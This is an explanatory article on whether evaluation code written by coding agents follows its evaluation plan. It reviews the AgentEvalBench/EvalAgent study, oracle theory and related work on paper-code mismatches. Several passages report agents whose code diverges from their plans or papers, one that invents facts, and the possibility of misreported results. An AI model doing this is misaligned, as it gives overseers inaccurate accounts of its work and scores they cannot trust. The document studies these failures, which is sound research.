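# Whether evaluation code written by language models implements the evaluation plan it was given

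## What does it mean for evaluation code to follow its plan?

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. The evaluation plan describes in writing what the evaluation measures and which metrics, cases and scoring rules it uses. The evaluation code runs the evaluation and produces the scores. Anyone who relies on the plan to interpret a score is trusting that the code follows the plan.

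A coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps, can now draft an evaluation plan from a request as bare as "evaluate this agent" and then write a program to carry it out. The program may run without error and still measure something other than what the plan specifies. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, Amazon's AWS AI Labs, May 2026) used the term "plan-code drift" for generated evaluations whose plans set out careful criteria for judging meaning but whose code counts keywords. The term fits any departure of evaluation code from its plan, whether or not the code runs. Plan-code alignment is the degree to which evaluation code does what its plan specifies, with nothing missing, altered or added.

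### A refund agent and two of its runs

In an invented example, an online shop lets a language-model agent answer refund requests. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's refund policy and issue refunds to a card. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The managers suspect that the agent sometimes issues refunds without checking, so they ask a coding agent to write an evaluation.

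The resulting plan is decent. Its single metric, a quantity the evaluation computes from the agent's behaviour, is how often the agent confirmed eligibility before paying. The evidence is the trace, the recorded steps of an agent's run, such as its messages, tool calls and their results. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs using written criteria called a rubric, reads each trace. Under this plan's rubric, a run earns 1 if the agent established the purchase date and compared it with the policy before calling the payment tool, and 0 if it paid without doing so. The plan lists forty test conversations, ten of them with customers who bought too long ago to be eligible.

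The code contains these two lines:

```
reply = run.final_reply.lower()
score = 1 if "refund" in reply and "eligible" in reply else 0
```

This is a keyword heuristic, a scoring rule that counts words or patterns from a fixed list. In a good run, the agent looks up the order, finds that the purchase is 12 days old, reads the policy and issues the refund. It writes to the customer, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you are inside our 30-day window. The money is on its way back to your card." Neither search word appears, so the run scores 0. In a bad run, the agent immediately calls the payment tool for a 90-day-old order and writes, "Your refund is complete. You were eligible under our policy." That run scores 1.

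The good run is a false rejection, because it fails even though its solution meets the requirements. The bad run is a false acceptance, since it passes without meeting them. A reply that admits the customer was "ineligible" for the refund also passes, because "ineligible" contains "eligible". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for people who build tests of agents, which says that a scorer that looks for a substring has to handle negation and agents that list every possible answer.

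Those two lines of code replaced a judgement of meaning with a word search, and the trace with the final reply. These are separate errors, and fixing only the word search would not help much. An LLM judge given only the reply from the bad run would see a confident statement of eligibility and would have no way to detect that no lookup took place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may announce a booking although no reservation exists in the database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into its method for generating verifiers, which are evaluation code that returns pass or fail for a candidate solution. When the database and the agent's messages both bear on a requirement, the method uses the database to decide.

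### From goal to score

An evaluation goes from a goal to a specification, a plan, code and finally a score. Each step can fail in a different way.

The goal is what people want, here a shop that pays only customers who qualify. A specification is the statement of requirements from which someone derives a plan, a task or a check. Requirements get lost between the goal and the specification because many of them are in places the specification's author does not look. In an example from Zhang and colleagues that resembles the invented shop, a refund task may also require the agent to get confirmation before the refund and to report afterwards. Both duties come from company policy and appear nowhere in the task text. An author who works from the task text alone will leave them out of the specification, and they will still be missing even if every later step follows the specification perfectly.

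A plan can fail to match its specification because its metric or cases are poorly chosen. Suppose the plan counted refunds that went to qualifying customers and supplied forty customers who all qualify. An agent that refunds everybody would score 100%. A similar problem occurred in τ-bench, a benchmark (a shared, standard evaluation) of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of tasks and outscored one built on the model GPT-4o. They compared the benchmark with the ability it should measure, so the scoring program may well have done what its designers intended.

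Plan-code drift arises when the plan is turned into code. Even correct code can later produce a bad score if its environment interferes with the run. For example, in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on mock websites, a rate limit on the sites kept agents from completing their work.

A wrong score looks much the same whether the plan or the code is at fault, but the repairs differ. Rewriting the refund code won't help if the managers forgot half their policy, and a better policy document won't fix a program that searches for the word "eligible".

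### Four ways for code to depart from a plan

To compare how faithfully two evaluations follow their plans, Zhou and colleagues use a rubric that asks the reviewer to look for misaligned metrics, implementation mismatches, missing planned features and unplanned features. Mismatches where the code has the right check but the wrong boundary are worth treating separately.

The refund code measures a planned metric another way. This departure is easy to overlook because the results file can still have a column with the planned name, "eligibility confirmed before payment", full of plausible ones and zeros. A real case comes from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. One instruction asked for an ordered list of drugs with one SMILES string (a text notation for molecular structure) per line, but the evaluation script searched the lines for drug names such as "Foscarnet".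 *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated audit found the contradiction after several rounds of human review had missed it, and that the benchmark's authors confirmed it. The audit compared the script with the task instruction because the materials it examined included no separate evaluation plan.

The code can also omit part of the plan. It might load only the first thirty conversations and so drop all ten customers who do not qualify, or it might leave out a planned metric. The average over whatever remains is still a number between 0 and 1, so the omission cannot be detected from the average alone.

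Code can also include a measure that nobody planned, such as response time. The extra number is only clutter if it has its own column, but averaging it into the total changes the quantity that the plan defined. A fast agent that never checks anything can then score higher than a slow and careful one.

Finally, the code may apply a planned check too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow version of the refund check would accept only one lookup tool as proof of confirmation, and would falsely reject runs in which the shop's agent used another tool that also shows the purchase date. A broad version would accept any lookup in the trace, and would falsely accept runs in which the agent looked up the purchase only after paying the refund. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, report a real example of a narrow check. For a task that involved handling a customer's credit-card request, OpenAI's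 GPT-6 Astra, working inside the coding tool Claude Code, wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations. The list omitted a read-only query about the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set. Yin and colleagues gave the model a task instruction and an environment, but no written evaluation plan, and scored its verifier against hidden test cases. The example therefore bears on drift only by analogy, in that the model had access to the requirement but wrote a check that was too narrow.

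A change of method is not drift if the engineer also amends the plan. For example, an engineer may find that judging forty long traces costs too much, switch to a cheaper check and write the change into the plan. The code then matches the plan again, and readers can see the new method and object to it. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (2026) restates each metric from its source paper as a specification before any model writes code, then records every assumption or deviation of the implementation in that specification.

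### Crashes and the test oracle problem

If the refund code crashes because a trace lacks a field, anyone can see the failure without having read the plan. In software testing, a procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour is called a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to William Howden's work in 1978 in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. The difficulty of getting such a procedure is the test oracle problem. They class crash detection as an "implicit" oracle, because a crash is an obvious fault that can be recognised without a detailed statement of what the program should do. Crash detection misses code that departs from the plan but exits without an error.

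In practice, a verifier's breakdown can be hard to tell apart from a judgement. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by letting a verifier return a pass, a fail or no verdict. But Yin and colleagues point out that if a verifier catches an internal error and then returns a fail, the decision is formally valid even though the verifier may never have finished its check.

Evaluation code is an oracle, since it decides whether an agent behaved correctly. Checking that code against a plan raises the oracle problem again, this time with the code as the system under test. The terms used here come from Barr and colleagues. *D(a)* means that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and *G(a)* means that the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, accepts it. The oracle is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning it makes no false acceptances, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning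 it makes no false rejections. In general an oracle cannot be both. The refund code is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts some incorrect behaviours and rejects some correct ones.

Defining drift requires a third verdict, *P(a)*, which means that the plan, properly carried out, would accept *a*. Drift is a disagreement between *D* and *P* on some possible run, while a disagreement between *P* and *G* is a fault in the plan. Agreement between *D* and *P* on the forty recorded runs does not rule out drift, because the agent might happen to write "refund" and "eligible" in exactly the runs where it checked properly, and that match could end after its next update.

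### Vague plans

All this assumes that the plan specifies what *P(a)* is. Plans often don't, or do so only for some runs. The refund plan, for example, gives no score for a run in which the agent refuses to pay and never looks anything up. A coding agent has to choose how to handle such a run, and no choice can fairly be called drift. If the plan had only called for "an assessment of how the agent handles eligibility", almost any program would have been compatible with it.

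Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and disagree about how to treat edge cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) similarly rejects as unreasonable the common assumption that a system has a single true oracle, since one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Anthropic describes two cases in which code did not match a task instruction, but the code contradicted the instruction in only one of them. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assumed a particular location. The fault was in the instruction, because it left the location open. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents were told to reach a stated score threshold, but the grading code required them to exceed it. In this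 case the code departed from the instruction, and models that followed the instruction lost marks.

### Bad plans and construct validity

Code can also follow a bad plan exactly. If the plan had called for a search for "refund" and "eligible", the two lines above would be aligned with it, and the score would be just as worthless. Conversely, a coding agent that received the keyword plan but wrote a careful LLM judge instead would have drifted from the plan and improved the evaluation. Alignment is a relation between the plan and the code, and whether the score is any good is a separate question for measurement theory.

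That theory starts from the construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Mathematical skill is one example. Construct validity concerns whether a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure, and the original form of the idea goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955.

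Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this tradition to generative AI using a chain of four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements. They separate conceptual debates (is this the right definition?) from operational ones (do the instruments measure what the definition describes?). An evaluation plan involves both, because it defines what counts as confirming eligibility and specifies an LLM judge to detect it. The plan can therefore have conceptual or operational flaws before anyone writes code, and drift adds an operational failure that the plan's author never chose.

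*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar chain to 445 language model benchmarks, in which a task and a metric stand in for a phenomenon and support a claim about it. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The reviewers worked from the articles that introduced the benchmarks, and only 53.4% of these offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. Reading the articles is a reasonable way to find weak definitions and ill-chosen metrics, but it would not reveal a scoring program that does something other than what its article describes.

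## How often do coding models depart from their own evaluation plans?

Nobody appears to have published an absolute rate of plan-code drift for evaluation code. The nearest evidence is the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which coding agents wrote a plan and then code from it, and a judge compared the two. It reports two examples of drift, a count of programs that use keyword heuristics, and a pairwise comparison of which program follows its own plan more faithfully. These results are good evidence that drift happens under ordinary prompting, but it is much harder to tell from them how often.

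### Twenty agents and five ways to evaluate them

Zhou and colleagues built AgentEvalBench, a benchmark of 20 existing agents, including a hotel search assistant, a tic-tac-toe player, a medical document processor and a network switch operator. The agents use nine software frameworks and average 957 lines of code. Each has five test scenarios. The researchers collected the agents' traces in advance, so differences between two evaluations could not come from changes in an agent's behavior.

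Each agent also has two evaluation requirements. The generic one asks for an evaluation of the agent and gives no further guidance. The specific one names a target, such as how well the hotel results match the requested location, dates and amenities. Two models wrote the evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, so every method produced 40 evaluations per model. There were five methods:

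- **Single prompt:** the model receives the agent's code, the traces and the requirement in one prompt and replies with a program. It has no tools.
- **Source code only:** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the agent's code but has no traces.
- **Direct coding:** Claude Code has both the code and the traces, and writes the evaluation straight away.
- **Plan-then-code:** Claude Code has the same material, but one prompt asks for an evaluation plan and a second asks for code that implements it.
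- **EvalAgent:** the researchers' own system also plans first and runs on Claude Code. It adds what they call evaluation skills, which are step-by-step instructions, templates, reusable code for reading traces, and up-to-date library documentation.

Only plan-then-code and EvalAgent produce a plan, so only their programs can depart from one. Plan-then-code's second prompt is essentially one sentence, so the method is close to what an engineer gets from an off-the-shelf coding agent. EvalAgent's coding instructions require the model to follow the plan exactly, and its plan template has a field that marks each metric as either code-based or scored by an LLM judge.

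### Eval@1

The study's main measure is Eval@1, the share of generated evaluations that run without error and produce meaningful results on the first attempt. An evaluation fails if it crashes, returns constant or all-zero scores, or runs on mocked data instead of the agent's real output. It also fails if it treats the agent's own predictions as the right answers, because the score is then the same whatever the agent does.

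With Sonnet 4.5 writing the code, EvalAgent reached 65%, the source-code-only setup 60%, direct coding 35%, plan-then-code 30% and the single prompt 17.5%. With Haiku 4.5, EvalAgent reached 62.5%, the source-code-only setup 45%, direct coding 17.5%, plan-then-code 32.5% and the single prompt 15%.

Eval@1 is stricter than a check for crashes, but it doesn't compare the code with the plan. The two-line refund scorer from the invented shop would pass because it reads real replies, doesn't crash, and returns a plausible mix of ones and zeros.

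A program can also follow its plan and fail Eval@1. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet 4.5 occurred because the code lacked a method that the evaluation library DeepEval needs in its default asynchronous mode. Zhou and colleagues judged the code structurally correct in all nine cases, and it worked once they switched that mode off. So neither the 35% failure rate nor the 65% pass rate measures how often code drifts from its plan.

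The measure seems to count some programs that its own rules should exclude. The rules exclude mocked data, but the paper attributes part of the high source-code-only score to evaluations that ran on test stubs, which are stand-ins for the real agent.

### A missing expert and thirty verbs

One of the 20 agents is a career assistant that helps people look for jobs, write CVs and prepare for interviews. For this agent, plan-then-code produced a 1,031-line plan that specified review by a subject-matter expert on a scale from 1 to 5. The code instead called a function named `check_keyword_presence()`. Checking for keywords is a poor substitute for an expert's judgment of whether the advice is sound, because bad advice tends to use the same words as good advice.

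The plan was partly at fault, because it required a human expert, which a Python program cannot supply, and nobody had arranged for one to rate the output. But the coding model had better options than a word search. It could have written a form for an expert to fill in, or stopped with a message that the metric needed a human. It could also have used an LLM judge with the same five-point scale, which would have departed from the plan but would still have judged meaning.

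The other case is a trip planner. Plan-then-code scored the planner's itineraries by searching them for action verbs from a fixed list of 30. Zhou and colleagues point out that "the museum was closed" gets the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent's program for the same planner gave an LLM judge written criteria covering research on the destination, local and restaurant recommendations, and a day-by-day schedule with timings.

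Counting verbs is a poor way to evaluate an itinerary under any plan. It is also drift only if this plan specified something else, and the paper shows the scoring code but not the matching passage of the plan. The paper's general account of drift suggests that the plan called for a judgement of meaning. The career assistant is a clearer example because the paper shows both the plan's wording and what the code did instead.

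### Counting keyword programs

The researchers also checked whether each program Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the generic requirement, one per agent and method, used keyword heuristics, an LLM judge, both or neither.

| Method | Plan first? | Keywords only | Keywords and judge | Judge only | Neither | Any keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | No | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 20 |
| Source code only | No | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 12 of 20 |
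| Direct coding | No | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 of 20 |
| Plan-then-code | Yes | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 of 20 |
| EvalAgent | Yes | 0 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 4 of 20 |

The table records what the code does but not what any plan called for, so the figure of 15 in 20 for plan-then-code can't be read as a drift rate of 75%. The first three methods had no plan to depart from, even when their code measured badly. The source-only program for the medical agent, for instance, counts terms such as "diagnosis" and "medication", so a reply saying that a diagnosis is wrong scores as well as a correct diagnosis.

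When a program was written from a plan, the plan may have called for keyword matching. Searching for a fixed string is a sensible way to check that a reply contains a booking reference, and EvalAgent's template explicitly allows code-based metrics. Ten of the 15 plan-then-code programs use both keyword matching and an LLM judge, which is consistent with code that follows a reasonable plan calling for both.

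The count also excludes drift that doesn't involve keywords, such as a dropped metric. Some omissions would be hard to spot even for a reviewer who had the plan. Across its 20 evaluations, plan-then-code produced 29 files that the main program never used, including 11 report generators and three generators of ground-truth answers. If a plan called for ground-truth answers, a reviewer could find a file with the right name and mark the item as done, even though the evaluation never used that file.

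The number of metrics also complicates the comparison between 15 and 4. A program counts if it has even one keyword metric, and plan-then-code programs had 12 metric classes on average, while EvalAgent's had 1.4. If each of a method's metrics has the same independent chance *p* of being a keyword heuristic, a program with *n* metrics contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For plan-then-code, 15 programs in 20 with *n* = 12 gives *p* ≈ 0.11. For EvalAgent, 4 in 20 with *n* = 1.4 gives *p* ≈ 0.15, or about 0.07 if *n* is 3, the number in the plan the paper describes. On this crude model, the two methods may have used keywords about equally often per metric.

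Plan-then-code had many more metrics, and so more chances to include an LLM judge, yet six of its programs had none, compared with three of EvalAgent's. Five of those six relied on keywords. The model therefore doesn't explain everything, and EvalAgent does seem to steer it towards judging meaning, though probably by less than the raw counts suggest.

### Which program follows its plan more faithfully?

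The study directly compares code with plans only when it judges EvalAgent against plan-then-code. For each of the 40 pairs, a Claude model with access to the files read both plans and both programs, then chose a winner or declared a tie on each of five dimensions, including plan-code alignment.

The judge applies the alignment rubric's four criteria in order of priority, starting with misaligned metrics. A program wins on that criterion if all its metrics match its plan and at least one of the other program's metrics does not. The two can tie only if all their metrics match their plans and they differ at most slightly in missing or unplanned features. The rubric has no clear outcome when both programs get a metric wrong, which seems likely when one of the plans has a dozen metrics.

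Zhou and colleagues ran the contest with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge and repeated it with Sonnet 4.5. The last column below shows the result of a sign test, which ignores ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining cases at least as unevenly. The test treats the pairs as independent, which can overstate the evidence for a difference because each agent appears twice.

| Code written by | Judge | EvalAgent wins | Ties | Plan-then-code wins | Sign test |
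|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 21 | 13 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 17 | 15 | 8 | 11% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 73% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 50% |

EvalAgent has a clear advantage for Haiku's code and a suggestive one for Sonnet's when Opus 4.5 is the judge, but hardly any advantage when Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. On code quality, by contrast, Opus 4.5 gave EvalAgent 36 wins out of 40 for both coding models.

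None of these rows gives an absolute rate, because a program can win with two departures or lose with one, depending on the program it is compared with. If the rubric is read strictly, a losing program should have at least one departure, so the losses give a minimum, but that minimum mostly reflects the choice of judge. For the same 40 EvalAgent programs written by Haiku, it is 6 with Opus 4.5 as judge and 15 with Sonnet 4.5.

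The two methods also had to implement plans of different lengths. For the generic requirement with Sonnet 4.5, EvalAgent's plans averaged 134 lines and plan-then-code's averaged 584. A shorter plan has fewer requirements that the code can fail to meet. If a model implemented each planned metric faithfully 95% of the time, it would implement every metric faithfully for 86% of three-metric plans and 54% of twelve-metric plans. EvalAgent could therefore score higher on alignment even if it implemented each metric no more reliably than plan-then-code.

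A short plan may work well for an engineer who only wants an evaluation that matches its plan. But the comparison doesn't measure how reliably a model carries out a given instruction, because the two methods never implemented the same plan.

### The judge and the experts

The tallies also depend on how well a Claude model can judge alignment. To check this, Zhou and colleagues recruited three experts with at least three years of experience in machine learning or AI engineering and no previous involvement in EvalAgent. The experts compared 40 pairs without knowing which method had produced each side. On metric relevance, Opus 4.5 agreed with the majority of the experts on 39 pairs. On alignment, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each agreed with the majority on only 24 pairs (60%).

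The experts rarely disagreed with one another about alignment. Any two gave the same verdict 95% of the time on average, which is the figure that would result if they were unanimous on 37 pairs and one expert dissented on each of three others. The paper attributes the low match on alignment to the question's inherent subjectivity, but if that were the main cause, the experts should have disagreed more often.

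In support of subjectivity, the paper cites a lower value of Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement among several raters for chance. The formula is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.700 for alignment, the lowest of the five dimensions. With *P*ₒ = 0.95, that value implies *P*ₑ ≈ 0.83. Chance agreement can be so high only if the experts gave one verdict most of the time, here in about 91% of their ratings. When one verdict dominates like this, a few dissents are enough to pull kappa down sharply. On plan quality, kappa was 0.885, and the raw agreement of 96.7% corresponds to just one dissent fewer.

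Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 read the files and matched the experts' majority verdict in 60% of pairs. A judge that always gave the experts' most common verdict would have matched the majority in roughly 90%.

The paper reports the experts' preferences only as totals across all five dimensions. Of those 200 judgements, 10.5% were ties and 10% were wins for plan-then-code, or about 20 each. Some 36 verdicts on alignment alone were the same, which is too many for either category, so the experts must have found EvalAgent's code more faithful to its plan in about nine pairs out of ten. That is a far bigger advantage than either Claude judge reported.

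Subjectivity also doesn't easily explain the results for plan quality. The experts agreed with one another almost perfectly, yet Opus 4.5 matched their majority in 50% of pairs and Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. If the question were too subjective to have a stable answer, Sonnet should not have done so much better on the same pairs.

So the judge is probably at fault, at least in part, but the experts' agreement doesn't prove that they were right. They spent an average of 68 minutes on a case, and their instructions allowed 20 to 30 minutes to read each plan with its code, which for plan-then-code typically meant nearly 2,500 lines. The experts did not know which method was which, but they could see which program was longer, and anyone who had already decided that the longer one was worse might have marked it down on alignment too. If several experts did this, their agreement would rise without their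 ratings becoming more accurate. The study has no set of programs with known departures, so it can't show whether the experts or the models were more accurate.

In a further check, Opus 4.5 judged the same comparisons three times. All three runs agreed in 76.3% of cases, but the breakdown by dimension leaves out alignment.

### Rates from neighbouring work

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports absolute rates for work closely related to evaluation code, the experiments that AI research agents run for their own papers. The agents wrote an experimental plan knowing their hardware and time budget, then ran the experiments and wrote a manuscript. The experiments departed from the plan or the manuscript in 17.9% of cases for Claude Code, 20.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code.

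These figures combine departures from the plan with departures from the manuscript, so the rate for the plan alone could be lower. But the paper's examples of mismatch are a planned baseline missing from the code and a planned ablation (a run with one component removed) that was never done. Omissions like these are easier to notice than a metric that keeps its planned name but measures something weaker, so a check that mostly caught omissions would undercount cases like the career assistant.

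In these results, the size of the plan probably affected the mismatch rate but didn't determine it. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per trial, and the paper attributes its high mismatch rate to plans that it could not carry out. But Claude Code planned 10.6, nearly twice as many as Codex's 5.7, and had a slightly lower mismatch rate than Codex.

Other studies compare code with a finished paper, and the rates of inconsistency they report vary widely. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 repositories written by research agents and found at least one inconsistency between claims and code in 28 of them (29%). The most common kind was a substantive difference in implementation. In eight repositories, the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the code contradicted the paper's claims, so rerunning the code and comparing the results would not have revealed the problem.

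In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and 90 of the 135 submissions (67%) had a mismatch between paper and code. The tasks and grading differ too much to compare this directly with the 29%, but the study adds evidence from newer models. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from autumn 2025, while *Into the Unknown* includes Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Taken together, most of its submissions still had mismatches, at least on hard, open-ended research.

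A mismatch between paper and code differs from drift, which is a departure from the plan. Because the paper is written after the code, an agent can depart from its plan and describe honestly what it did, leaving the paper and code consistent. It can also carry out its plan and then misreport the result. To measure drift, a reviewer needs a plan written before the code. The task specification in *Into the Unknown* required a timestamped plan file written before the evaluation ran, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records of some kind.

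Studies of ordinary programming offer looser analogies. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined context files, which hold developers' standing instructions for coding agents. Among 2,053 instructions that could be checked against real code changes, mean compliance was 59.8%, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never. If the same is true of evaluation plans, drift will cluster in certain kinds of plan item, and an average rate will describe few of them well. The 59.8% figure may itself be affected by drift, because it depends on checking scripts that a language model wrote and people verified only by sampling.

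*From Plan to Action* (2026) gave programming agents a plan of ordered steps and measured how closely they followed it. Compliance was on average 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks of software repair tasks. But an agent can complete every step in order and still write the wrong metric, so compliance with the steps is weak evidence of what the resulting code measures.

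*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) measures drift in ordinary code changes on an absolute scale. One model lists what a change does without seeing the change's summary or test plan. Another model compares that list with the developer's inferred intent and scores drift from 0 to 100, based on unmet intentions and unrequested changes. Unlike a head-to-head comparison of two programs, this score can show that both are bad. The paper's test set is deliberately balanced across levels of drift, so it can be used to test the scorer but not to estimate how common drift is in practice.

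Two studies from autumn 2026, by Yin and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, examined verifiers written by newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. These models worked from task statements instead of evaluation plans, so an error may come from misreading the task as easily as from code that doesn't do what the model intended.

*BenchMeUp* (2026) uses a set-up better suited to measuring these departures. A model turns a researcher's specification into a construction plan with stages, checks and expected outcomes. Agents then build the parts of a benchmark, and the framework reruns their scripts in a clean environment and compares the results with the outcomes in the plan. Counting the failed comparisons would give an approximate rate of departure from the plan, but only for departures that make a result differ from its expected outcome.

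### The Agent-EvalKit release

Amazon distributes the tools behind its study as an open-source toolkit, Agent-EvalKit, and AWS News Feed (2026) lists the company's introduction to it under 11 June. HKU SPACE's *Evaluate AI agents systematically with Agent-EvalKit*, a repost of that introduction, says the toolkit works with Claude Code, the only coding agent in the study, and with Kiro CLI and Kilo Code. The toolkit's planning phase pairs every metric with a concrete evaluation method, and the post recommends starting with two or three metrics. Both practices could plausibly reduce drift, but the post gives no figure for alignment.

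Its list of good practices includes reviewing the generated test cases and periodically comparing LLM judges with human experts, but not comparing the generated metric code with the plan. That check would be worth adding because users can rerun any phase on its own with new guidance. Someone who revises the plan but forgets to rerun the evaluation phase will still have code for the old plan.

The post demonstrates the toolkit on a travel research agent, which scored 83.9% for response quality and 32.3% for faithfulness, a measure of whether its answers rest on what its tools returned. The agent had been inventing exchange rates and temperatures when its web searches came back empty. One of the recorded runs shows such an invention, so the problem exists even if the scoring code is wrong. However, the 32.3% figure is reliable only to the extent that the code that computed it matches the faithfulness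 metric in the plan.

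## Why does the code depart from the plan?

No published experiment appears to vary a possible cause of plan-code drift and measure how often the code then departs from the plan. The tests by Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they mostly measure first-attempt success (Eval@1), and a program can succeed on its first attempt while measuring the wrong thing. The explanations below therefore rest on experiments on related outcomes, programs that researchers inspected, and reasoning. None of these studies tests whether a model departs from a plan on purpose.

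### Judgements that are hard to code

One line in a plan, such as "Rate the advice from 1 to 5", can take a lot of work to program. To do this with an LLM judge, the code needs access to a model, the right model name, a rubric and a way to extract a number from the reply, and every run costs money. A word search is easier to program because it takes one line and always returns a number.

The career assistant and the trip planner from the last section both fit this explanation. But both cases come from inspecting finished programs, which isn't enough to tell why the model chose a word search.

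Some of the counts by Zhou and colleagues also suggest that coding models tend to measure whatever is easy to count. The coding agent used an LLM judge in 14 of 20 programs when it had only the source code, but in 9 of 20 when it also had traces. Keyword heuristics became rarer too, and the researchers report that the agent shifted towards parsing durations and counting calls. A trace already contains those numbers, but it has no field for the quality of the answer. The agent wrote no plan in either case, so this is evidence of a general preference for countable things, not of departure from a plan. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, still generally preferred the programs written with traces.

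### Missing documentation

Libraries change after a model's training ends, so the model writes evaluation code with calls that no longer work. An experiment tested the effect of removing EvalAgent's access to Context7, a service it uses to look up current library documentation. Without the service, Eval@1 fell from 65.0% to 20.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.5% to 47.5% for Haiku 4.5. In most of the failures without documentation, the code omitted the prefix `bedrock/` from the judge model's name, which the library needs to find the right provider.

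The evidence that a library problem can lead to a weaker metric comes from an inspected case. For the hotel search agent, the specific requirement asked how well the results matched the requested location, dates and amenities. The program written without documentation checked location by matching strings. If the query mentioned both San Francisco and the Financial District, a reply containing "financial district" scored 1 and one containing only "san francisco" scored 0.5. Everything else scored 0, so the program would give 0 to every possible answer to one of the benchmark's example queries, which asks for Hilton hotels in Miami. With documentation, EvalAgent wrote an LLM judge that considered the city, the district and the distance, and gave a reason for its score.

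Eval@1 doesn't measure how often programs replace a judge with keyword matching, and may hide it. A program that falls back to keywords avoids the library call that would have crashed, so it is more likely to pass. The 45-point drop for Sonnet reflects programs that failed, but some of those that passed may also have left out a judge. This might partly explain why Haiku did better than Sonnet without documentation. The researchers note that Haiku's code is simpler and builds on the evaluation library's classes less often, which avoids some library errors but could also mean that it uses fewer judges.

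Documentation did not end the trouble. Of Sonnet's 14 failures with EvalAgent, 13 fell into categories involving the evaluation library DeepEval, including the nine asynchronous-mode failures described earlier. Haiku's 15 were more varied:

- six misused Python's own functions;
- five treated text timestamps as numbers;
- two misused DeepEval;
- two were import or syntax errors.

Most of the agents whose evaluations failed had a failure under only one of their two requirements, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that generating the code again may often help. It probably would help with crashes. But each retry also gives the model another chance to replace the call that crashed with something that can't crash. If retries stop as soon as the program runs, a keyword heuristic would be accepted. This risk is an inference, as the study didn't test retries.

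### Long plans and unused code

Plan-then-code produced far more than the other methods. These figures cover the programs that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the generic requirement. The last column is a total across 20 agents and the others are averages.

| Method | Lines of plan | Lines of code | Files | Unused files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | – | 694 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Source code only | – | 1,068 | 5.1 | 20 |
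| Direct coding | – | 844 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Plan-then-code | 584 | 1,902 | 8.6 | 29 |
| EvalAgent | 134 | 289 | 2.0 | 0 |

One of the agents answers questions about events, restaurants and weather in a city. To evaluate it, plan-then-code produced 2,290 lines of code in 22 files, with separate evaluators for accuracy, coverage, functionality, performance, quality and robustness. EvalAgent produced 207 lines in two files. When a program has more pieces, it is easier to write a piece that the plan calls for and never connect it to the score.

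However, models also leave unused files when they have no plan. The source-only method left 20, of which 19 were test files that nothing ran. Plan-then-code stands out for the kind of file it left unused. It left 11 unused report generators, compared with only three for direct coding, and it was the only method that left unused generators of ground-truth answers.

The researchers also compared direct coding with plan-then-code, counting a tie as half a win. Direct coding won 73.8% of the time when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 56.4% when Haiku did. Planning slightly lowered Eval@1 for Sonnet and nearly doubled it for Haiku. The paper's conclusion that planning without evaluation knowledge hurts more than it helps therefore rests mostly on the Sonnet results.

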